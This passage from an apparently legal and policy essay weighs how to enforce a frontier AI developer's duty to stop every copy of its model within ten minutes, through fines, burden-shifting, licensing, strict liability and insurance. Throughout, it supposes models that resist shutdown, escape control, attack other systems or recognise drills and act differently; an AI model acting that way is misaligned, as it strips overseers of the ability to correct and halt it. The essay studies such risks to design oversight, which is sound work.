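*p* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *p*.

Suppose proper shutdown tests would delay a model's release, avoiding the delay is worth $50 million to the developer, and the chance of a penalty is 20%. To deter a violation, the fine would have to exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2). At SB 53's cap of $1 million, the expected fine for one violation is $200,000. Even if the state fined every offender, a single fine at the cap could not deter a violation worth more than $1 million.

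The chance of a penalty is the chance that the regulator detects a violation multiplied by the chance that it then proves a breach. A 20% chance could mean that the regulator detects half of all violations and wins 40% of those cases. If a vague standard cut its win rate to 4%, the overall chance would drop to 2% and the fine needed would rise to $2.5 billion. The advocates worry mostly about detection, while the industry's complaint about vagueness concerns proof.

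Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $75,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine equals roughly 13 minutes of revenue. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion that quarter, it equals less than eight minutes. Revenue is only a rough guide to what a company can afford or what a delay would cost it. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, and a late launch would not stop sales of its older models.

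Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). The $10 million maximum would not have changed the result in this example, but the European maximum might.

| Maximum fine | Expected penalty at a 20% chance | Expected penalty at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the late amendments) | $2 million | $200,000 |
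| $1.2 billion (EU AI Act, 3% of a $40 billion annual turnover) | $240 million | $24 million |

With a 20% chance of a penalty, the European fine would deter a company from taking the $50 million gain, but with a 2% chance, even that fine would be too small. The EU's main safety duty is also a duty of effort, so much of the weakness that advocates see in SB 53 comes from its cap on penalties.

### Costs beyond the fine

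Defenders of softer duties reply that a fine is only part of what a company could lose. In the same example, a $1 million fine would deter if it also led to $249 million in other losses. That is about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter, and a company could plausibly lose that much if a few large customers left.

A developer would have to commit 250 violations, each with a 20% chance of the maximum fine, for its expected fines to match a gain of $50 million. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of at least three violations this year, which the company denies, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

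An injunction could cost a company far more than a fine, because a court can order the company to change how it works. California is seeking one in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it alleges were unlawful. Giving up profits would replace only part of the fine needed to deter a company. If the company in the example also had to hand back its $50 million, that fine would fall only from $250 million to $200 million. The suit's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both come from general law, so a win for the state would not by itself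 show that a self-written AI duty has much force.

The best evidence that reputation can influence a developer comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the original policy was meant to work through embarrassment, because a company that had publicly tied a safeguard to safe development would try hard not to fall short. He believes this worked for the protections that stop users from tricking the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate, and he doubts the company would have made these protections as robust without the pledge. He is an insider describing his own project, but in his account a promise that no regulator could enforce changed what the company built.

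The effect weakened at the next level, where the required safeguards seemed out of reach. Karnofsky recalls the goals as "daunting and abstract". Staff could pursue long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Reputation therefore seems to have worked much better when the safeguard was difficult but achievable than when nobody knew how to build it.

A company can also protect its reputation by withdrawing a promise openly. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, accept that Anthropic's pledge to pause had made releasing an inadequately protected model more damaging to the company's reputation. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they preferred that it withdraw the pledge openly rather than keep a promise it would not honour.

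Public pressure can lead a company to support stricter rules. In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, partly by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That was a bigger concession than a $1 million fine was likely to produce, but OpenAI made it only after a serious incident had become public.

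A higher fine would not make a vague standard clearer either. Even with a cap of $250 million, a developer would not know how much research into shutdown was enough. A cautious developer might overspend or withdraw its model, while a bolder one might bet that the state could never prove its case.

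## The view that effort duties bind when the developer must justify itself

A developer can bet on the state failing to prove its case only if the state bears the burden of proof. A legislature can keep an open-ended duty but put that burden on the company, as Britain has done in workplace safety for half a century. The British government has defended the result as a strict system, in which employers are automatically liable to criminal penalties unless they establish a narrow defence. On this view, a duty of effort is weak only when a company can win without showing what efforts it made.

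### The British test

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". A similar duty protects members of the public whom the business may affect, and the courts have read "risk" in that duty to mean the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. A breach of either duty is a crime even if nobody is injured.

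The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". The usual definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over the death of a miner when part of an unsecured underground roadway gave way. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out the precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

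The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, applies this as a presumption in favour of the precaution. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs, but the law can require a measure that costs more than it is worth. If a precaution costs *C* and the harm it prevents is worth *B*, the employer must adopt it unless

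*C* > *D* × *B*,

where *D* is the "disproportion factor". No court has fixed *D*, and HSE has no formula for it beyond the principle that it should rise with the risk.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* considers a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, eliminating that risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE thinks multiplying this figure by a factor of more than 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

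In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance criticised the test's use of the word "gross", according to SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. If the factor were 1, the chemical company would have to spend only £9,283 on precautions.

Several of HSE's other rules would matter to a frontier developer. HSE ignores a company's ability to pay, so a start-up would be held to the same standard as a large company. A company can count lost production as a cost, but if a precaution only delays production, it can count little more than the lost interest. HSE also warns that even a universal practice may fall short of the law. Where a new technology has no established good practice, the company must follow whatever practice does apply, then consider what more it could do and compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles.

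### Who has to prove it

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975, an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. The employment minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants, as part of their duty, "will already have considered" which precautions were practicable, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*).

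The main challenge to section 40 came in *R v Davies* (December 2002). A reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor to death, and the owner of the plant hire firm argued that the section violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal accepted that a jury might convict despite having a reasonable doubt, but held that the rule was justified. It reasoned that people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept its controls, and that they know what they did and why. It also worried that if the prosecution had to prove what the defendant should have done, the most serious cases might be the hardest to win, because they could be complicated and only the defendant might have the relevant expertise.

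That last reason fits frontier AI closely, since a developer usually knows far more about its model than any regulator does.

The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *R v Chargot* (2008), and defendants have since failed to reopen the question. In *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), a nursing home company and one of its directors were awaiting trial over the death of a resident scalded in a bath. Their lawyers argued in the Court of Appeal that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that both sides in such trials call experts anyway, and that a director could now go to prison for up to two years even if the jury was unsure of his guilt. The court had counted the absence of a prison sentence in the rule's favour when it decided *Davies*. The judges in 2021 mostly did not address these arguments because they considered themselves bound by *Chargot*.

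Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the required result was not achieved, though they need not identify each thing the defendant did wrong, according to the LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a case summary from a London solicitors' association. The court in *Davies* said this step was "not a formality" where the cause of an accident was unknown or debatable, according to the summary *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*. When somebody has been hurt at work, the facts of the accident are usually enough proof. Prosecutors may need more evidence when nobody was injured, according to SHP's account of *Chargot*.

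A reversed burden also weakens a developer's legal reason to leave a shutdown design untested. A developer that must prove the design was not practicable needs evidence, and a failed test is some of the best it could have, so having no test results would no longer be the safest position. Some reluctance to test would remain, because a successful test would still oblige the developer to install the design unless the cost was grossly disproportionate.

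### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British standard was too lenient. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of practicability. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission argued that employers should be responsible for any harm at work except harm caused by exceptional events. Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a guarantee against all risk, and that the defence British law gave employers was narrow and took no account of their finances.

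The Commission lost because it bore the burden of proof, which is a common reason for regulators to lose. The court held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and the Commission had itself conceded that employers need not eliminate every risk. The Commission had to prove its allegation without relying on presumptions, and the court held that it had not shown how the British wording narrowed the employer's duty. The ruling therefore left the British standard in force without positively endorsing it.

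### Prosecutions in practice

HSE wins most of the cases it brings. In the year to March 2025 it completed 246 prosecutions, with a 96% conviction rate and more than £33 million in fines, according to its *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). At its annual meeting in July 2026 it reported 250 prosecutions over the latest 12 months, with an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines, according to *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a note by the law firm Gordons.

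These rates show that an open-ended duty can support criminal convictions year after year. They don't show how much section 40 contributes, because HSE chooses which cases to bring. The hazards in *Davies* and *AH Ltd*, a reversing vehicle and scalding water, are also ones a jury can understand and other employers know how to control. A prosecution over a safeguard that nobody has built would be much harder.

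HSE exerts most of its influence outside the courts. In the year to March 2025, its inspectors issued about 3,200 notices requiring improvements and 1,200 prohibiting work that put people at risk of death or serious injury. HSE found that 77% of the businesses it visited took action as a result. It had almost 3,000 full-time-equivalent staff that year and carried out 14,927 proactive inspections the next (provisional figure, HSE (2026)). A state that copied the British Act's wording but lacked the inspectors to enforce it would get much less from it.

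Even HSE's enforcement has varied a good deal under the same legal standard. Convictions fell from 672 in 2015/16 to 361 in 2018/19, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*. HSE suggested two possible reasons: defence lawyers were raising more challenges over sentencing, and an unusual number of inspectors were still in training.

Deaths at work have fallen steeply since Parliament passed the Act. Elliott and Appleby's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* reports that more than 650 people a year were dying then. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* reports 126 workers killed in 2025/26. Elliott and Appleby attribute much of the fall to the Act but say social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain lost most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over the same period, so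 the fall is weak evidence for any particular legal wording.

### Data security, copyright filters and tugboats

Three other duties show how courts treat effort when the technology keeps changing.

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risk. In 2019 hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. One of them sued, and the case (C-340/21) reached the European Court of Justice. The court held in December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But it also held that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate, and that the national court had to examine them itself instead of treating an expert's report as automatically decisive. The case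 was a claim for compensation, so the ruling does not settle what a regulator must prove before imposing a fine.

Copyright law gives a clearer example of a best-efforts duty that depended on one technology. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, a large video-sharing platform is liable for unlicensed uploads unless it demonstrates, among other things, that it made "best efforts" to keep out works that the rights holders had identified. Poland challenged the rule in Case C-401/19, arguing that it forced platforms to filter what people posted. The court largely agreed that the rule had this effect, because platforms receiving huge numbers of uploads would have to use automatic recognition tools and nobody at the hearing could name an alternative.

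The court upheld the rule in 2022 because the directive also protected lawful speech. Platforms owed only best efforts to block infringing works, but they had to ensure that their filters did not keep lawful uploads offline. A filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from infringing uploads would be unacceptable. So the best-efforts duty compelled companies to use a particular kind of tool, recognition technology, which YouTube had been running since 2007. If no such technology had existed, the duty could hardly have required more than research and manual checks.

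*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, addressed whether a company can be liable when it does no less than its rivals. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. They had no working radio sets, so they missed the weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices" and that courts rather than custom decide what prudence requires.

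This partly answers the worry that a regulator has nothing to compare a developer with when all its rivals lack a safeguard. If no developer ran full shutdown drills, a court could still find them all careless, because drills are affordable and how to run one is obvious. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable in 1932, so Hand's reasoning does not extend to a device that nobody can yet buy or build.

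### Estimating the risk from a frontier model

The British test requires at least a rough judgement of the harm that a precaution would prevent. Engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant from the record of similar equipment. No comparable record exists for a model that escapes its developer's control and causes a catastrophe.

Suppose that a shutdown system would cost $20 million a year, that the accident it guards against would do $1 billion of damage, and that the disproportion factor is 10. The developer must install the system if it would lower the yearly chance of the accident by at least 1 in 500, since

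10 × (1/500) × $1 billion = $20 million.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Share of accidents the system would stop | Most the developer must spend per year | Must it install the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | One in ten | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | $100,000 | No |

Informed people could defend any of these rows. An unproven safeguard adds to the uncertainty, because its success rate is as uncertain as the accident it is supposed to prevent. HSE's explosion example avoids this problem by assuming that the precaution removes the whole risk.

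HSE's checklist does have a rule for doubtful figures. It says that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a company that hasn't used the most cautious value can't rely on costs that exceed the limit by less than that factor. If the rule were applied to the thousandfold range in the table, a developer that chose the lower estimate could almost never justify omitting a safeguard on cost alone. The most pessimistic credible estimate would then decide most cases, and the parties would argue over which estimates are credible.

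HSE limits that argument in ordinary workplaces by expecting employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and by not insisting on every theoretical precaution. A developer might say that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reject that defence in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. Their paper promotes a system for registering and controlling agents, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but their legal point is conventional. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer would struggle to call another escape unforeseeable, though it could still dispute how likely one was and how much damage it would do.

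The dispute hardly matters when a precaution is cheap. If a timed shutdown drill costs $100,000 a year, the developer in this example has to run it even on the lowest estimate, provided the drill would expose any fault that would otherwise make the shutdown fail. The test is therefore most demanding for drills, record-keeping and staffing, and least demanding for expensive research with an uncertain result.

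### The shutdown duty with the burden reversed

In this form, the shutdown duty might read:

*(1) A frontier developer shall ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it can stop every copy of its model within ten minutes of an order to do so.*

*(2) In any proceedings under this section, it is for the developer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.*

*(3) A developer may not rely on doubt about whether a measure works if it could reasonably have tested that measure and did not.*

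The first two subsections follow the British Act. The third, which has no counterpart there, is meant to stop developers from benefiting from their own failure to test.

Suppose an inspector orders a drill and the developer takes 40 minutes to halt the models on its own research systems. The developer has not achieved the required result, so it has to explain why it could not have halted them faster. OpenAI's 35-second system would make that difficult. HSE does not treat one company's unusually high standard as binding on others, and it lets a company drop a stricter standard it set for itself. But the developer would still have to show that a comparable system was grossly disproportionate for its own operations.

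The obvious precaution against copies on other people's servers is not to publish the model's weights. HSE accepts that it can't reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depends on it, though it expects such cases to be rare. An open-source developer would say that publication is the essence of its business. A regulator might reply that the business is supplying AI, which a company can also do through its own servers. The clause leaves that dispute to a court, so it would not ban open release outright, as the result version would.

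The clause would work least well against a model that resists being stopped. Before the developer has to prove anything, the regulator must show that the developer could not have stopped the model. Without a valid test, the regulator may be unable to show this until an accident happens. One remedy is to require approval in advance. Operators of some major hazards in Britain must submit a safety case, a written argument that their risks are under control, and HSE can reject it or prevent further work. The company must therefore resolve doubts about safety before anyone is in danger. California's proposal that developers demonstrate that they can shut down a model follows similar reasoning.

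The court must also be able to judge the developer's answer. Suppose the developer's experts testify that no known method would have stopped the model, and the state's experts say that another year of research might have produced one. A judge who can't tell which side is right must now rule against the developer. This gives the regulator considerable leverage, but the reasoning in *Davies* applies less well here. The judges in that case thought the reversed burden fair because a defendant has ready access to the facts. A frontier developer knows what it tried, but it may have no better idea than the regulator whether anything else would have worked, so it could do everything possible and still lose because it had no way to prove it. SB 53's penalties are civil, so a similar clause in California would not put anyone in prison on that basis, but in practice the developer would be under a duty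 of result for this one safeguard.

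## The view that developers should be held to results

Some people would impose a duty of result openly rather than by shifting the burden of proof. Some of them want developers to prove that a model is safe before they train or release it. Others would let developers go ahead but make them pay for any harm the model causes, however careful they were. Under either approach, courts would not have to decide how hard a developer had tried.

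### Proof before permission

The strictest proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely.

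Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a threshold, for example 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. Nobody could keep more than about 16 leading AI chips, together worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since models could otherwise improve without bigger runs.

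A developer could not get an exemption by showing that its own model was safe. The halt would end only when the whole field had made enough progress, and the US and China would control the decision to end it through an executive council. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They accept that this could take decades. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, more forceful efforts to disrupt their projects.

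Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want American law to permanently ban artificial superintelligence, regardless of any evidence that a system is safe. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

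The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from before the bill's release, Sanders and Casar also proposed a "corporate death penalty" and wanted the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands".

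The bill's widest provision covers six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the ability to automate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said today's models can do both. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already offer. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that leaves open whether it would ban the most capable ones.

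A third proposal would require developers to prove that the risk of failure is below a set number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a quantified safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI stays within them. For the shutdown duty, the world model would cover the developer's machines and the ways its AI could interfere with them. The specification would require every copy to stop within ten minutes. Before deploying the model, the developer would have to prove to a regulator that the chance of failure was below, say, one in a million for each shutdown order.

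Tests alone could hardly support such a figure. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million orders would therefore take about three million drills without a failure. Even those would be weak evidence if the model could distinguish drills from real orders.

A mathematical proof avoids the drills, but it holds only for the world model it assumes. If that world model omits a route out of the data centre, the AI can still escape even though the proof is valid. Nobody has a world model detailed enough to cover everything a frontier AI might do, so strictly requiring a proof would also stop deployment for now.

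### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants officials to be able to block dangerous models without stopping the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believes companies can build it safely.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the rules Amodei wants. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using it internally or released it. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

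A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He also suggests a related rule that would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait.

Unclear evidence would affect these powers differently. It helps the developer if a regulator must find an unacceptable risk before acting, but it can keep a model out of use if models above a threshold must meet a safety standard. The second power is much closer to requiring proof of safety before use, and legislators would have to say which side bears the burden of proof under each.

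Anthropic is trying out parts of the plan. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safety and security work falls short, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before it lets a new frontier-advancing model help improve the next generation. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has done enough, as it did under the pause commitment it dropped in February.

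Critics have called the outline too weak. Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests but points out that the major companies already test their models before release, and asks what would give the tests "teeth". A power to block training would give them some force, provided that officials knew which results should trigger it.

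### When nobody can supply the proof

Requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban if nobody can do it, and Scher and colleagues accept this. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risks that governments tolerate elsewhere, for example in nuclear power. For anyone who shares that estimate, avoiding the risk is worth going years without more capable AI. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would weigh the lost medical and economic benefits very differently.

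A national ban also leaves other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is why they want a treaty. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient today, but concede that there is no political will for it and that advances in AI would make it less effective.

A ban could also delay proof that a safeguard works, because researchers may need capable models to learn how such models resist control and which defences are effective. Scher and colleagues would leave current AI in use, so some of that research could continue, though its findings might not apply to stronger models.

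People who think a ban would sacrifice too much would phase the requirement in. A regulator could begin with the properties it can already test and demand more as models cross capability thresholds. Amodei's outline would work roughly this way. But a regulator under pressure to approve a model might accept extensive documentation in place of proof. The developer would then in effect owe only a duty of effort, and could cite the official approval in court.

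### Payment after failure

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can show that it was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A neighbour whose wall collapses has to show that the explosion brought it down, but not that the blaster should have used less dynamite.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should extend the rule to AI by treating the training and deployment of advanced models as abnormally dangerous.

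Holding developers to results would remove the hardest dispute under the British test. A judge would no longer have to decide whether another year of research might have produced a working shutdown method. The developer would have to decide that beforehand, knowing it would pay if it was wrong. It may not know the answer either, but it can spend money to find out.

Strict liability also affects whether a company trains a risky model at all. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a negligence rule gives companies too little reason to limit a dangerous activity. A company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding how much of the activity to do. Strict liability makes the company pay for those accidents, which gives it a reason to consider them in that decision.

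Amodei would keep liability based on fault. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them. So he would require results before release but judge effort after an accident. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal for a federal law, relies more on existing rules, arguing that courts can already compensate people for harm from AI and that this is likely to be enough for the next few years. Neither position helps a victim who can't show what a careful developer would have done about an unproven safeguard.

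Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, offer a partial answer that also relies on a duty of care. They want developers to document their safety decisions thoroughly, which would give courts better evidence and protect companies that behaved responsibly. They also borrow a rule from nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security is liable for harm that outsiders cause. An AI company would likewise be responsible if someone misused its system. A court would still have to decide what security was adequate, whereas under strict liability it would decide only whether the model caused the harm. Causation can be difficult to establish too, for example if a hacker used three companies' models in one attack.

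### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and each year its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control and doing $1 trillion of damage. A better shutdown system would cost $200 million a year and halve that chance.

The system is worth buying for society, because it prevents an average of $500 million of damage a year (1/2,000 × $1 trillion). But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the system saves it an average of just $25 million. A company that thinks only about money will go without. In general, if *H* is the harm, *A* the company's assets, *C* the yearly cost of a precaution and *r* the reduction in the yearly chance of harm, strict liability leads the company to take the precaution only when

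*r* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*) > *C*.

Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance reduces it, because the insurer has to pay when the company can't and charges for that risk in advance. If premiums accurately follow the risk, the figures become:

| Insurance on top of the company's $50 billion | Total available after a disaster | Yearly saving from the shutdown system | Does it cover the $200 million cost? |
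|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $25 million | No |
| $16 billion | $66 billion | $33 million | No |
| $350 billion | $400 billion | $200 million | Only just |
| $950 billion | $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |

The $16 billion is roughly what America's nuclear insurance scheme could pay after a reactor accident, using contributions from the whole industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the insurance available. Kierans and colleagues suggest that caps could encourage AI companies to adopt certified safety practices, though they note that a cap does not reduce the possible damage. In this example, a $16 billion cap would cut the developer's saving to $8 million a year, so the certificate would have to require the shutdown system directly.

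Premiums also have to fall when a safeguard works, but an insurer can't test whether a model resists shutdown any better than a regulator can. Insurers do have some advantages over courts because they can inspect before an accident, charge more when they are unsure, or refuse cover. Kierans and colleagues cite Decker and Rauhut's finding that insurers increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they are run. An AI insurer would probably do the same, so it would still be judging the developer's effort, but before an accident and with its own money at stake.

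A company that posts a bond puts up money in advance and loses it if a stated event occurs. American coal companies have to post one before surface mining and recover the money once they have restored the land. No developer could post a bond large enough to cover a $1 trillion disaster, but a smaller one could depend on something an inspector can measure. For example, a developer might forfeit $1 billion if it failed an unannounced shutdown drill. If its capital costs 5% a year, the bond would cost the developer about $50 million a year even if it passed every drill.

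### Making near misses expensive

Liability comes too late for harm that nobody can reverse, and after the worst disasters there might be no court left to award damages. Insurance doesn't fully solve this, because no insurer can cover a loss that would destroy the insurer too.

Weil proposes charging developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. If a model does limited damage in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

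In the example above, suppose that a model escapes in 5% of years and that 1 escape in 50 becomes the $1 trillion disaster, so the yearly chance of disaster is still 1 in 1,000. The company could not pay $950 billion of that loss. Divided among the 49 near misses that occur for each disaster, the unpaid part comes to about $19 billion per near miss, which the company can afford. A system that halved the number of escapes would now save the company about $500 million a year, well above the system's $200 million cost.

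Someone would have to estimate the 1 in 50, though, and no one has the data. The court would have to resolve the kind of scientific dispute that strict liability was supposed to avoid, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. If an escape did $10 million of damage, a $19 billion award would be 1,900 times as large. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld an award of $10 million on damages of $19,000, partly because the scheme could have done much more harm, but that award was only about 526 times the damages.

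The charge could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face attack, but a company facing a $19 billion bill for a near miss would have a strong reason to conceal it. The scheme would therefore need outside monitoring or a large discount for prompt disclosure.

### The shutdown duty in both forms

As a condition of permission, the clause could read:

*(1) A frontier developer shall not train or use a frontier model unless the regulator has certified that the developer can stop every copy of it within ten minutes of an order to do so.*

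*(2) The regulator shall refuse the certificate if the evidence leaves this in doubt.*

A developer can't run a drill on a model it hasn't trained yet, so the regulator would have to certify in stages. The developer might stop its previous model to get permission to begin, then repeat the drill at set points during training. OpenAI could probably pass the drill on its own research systems, given its 35-second halt. No developer could pass with a model that might recognise the drill and behave differently, so subsection (2) would stop the training of any model capable enough to make that a real worry. A phased version could certify the developer's own systems in the first year and cloud providers' systems in the second, and leave resistant models until a valid test exists. This would avoid the ban, but it would postpone the most important part of the duty.

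As a duty to pay, it could read:

*(1) A frontier developer shall pay for all harm that any copy of its model does more than ten minutes after an order to stop it, whether or not the developer took care.*

*(2) Before training the model, the developer shall hold insurance or post a bond for an amount that the regulator sets.*

This version lets a developer train a model that it may be unable to stop, but the developer bears the financial risk. It is hard on developers that publish their models' weights, because they would owe money for copies they could not control for as long as those copies circulated. If no insurer would cover that liability, subsection (2) would in effect ban open release.

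A weakness of this clause is that the clock starts only when someone gives the order. AI agents could attack other companies undetected for months and do all their damage before the order, and the developer would owe nothing under the clause. A drafter could start the clock when the model first acts outside its instructions, but the court would then have to work out when that was.

A legislature could also combine the clauses, requiring developers to get a certificate for the drills that an inspector can time and to pay for harm from everything else. That would still not protect against a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, caused by a model whose resistance no one can test. A legislature that wanted certainty in that case would have to forbid the model.

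## The view that regulators should enforce reporting and verification instead

A legislature that doesn't want to forbid a model can require the developer to produce evidence about a safeguard without requiring that the safeguard work. If the safeguard is a shutdown system, for example, the developer would have to explain what it is doing about shutdown, report its test results, including the bad ones, and let outsiders check them. It would break the law by staying silent, lying or refusing access. A regulator can usually prove silence or a refusal more easily than a lack of effort.

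Supporters of this approach argue that regulators don't know enough to say which safeguard to require, and that the companies that know most have little reason to volunteer the information.

### Regulating the planning

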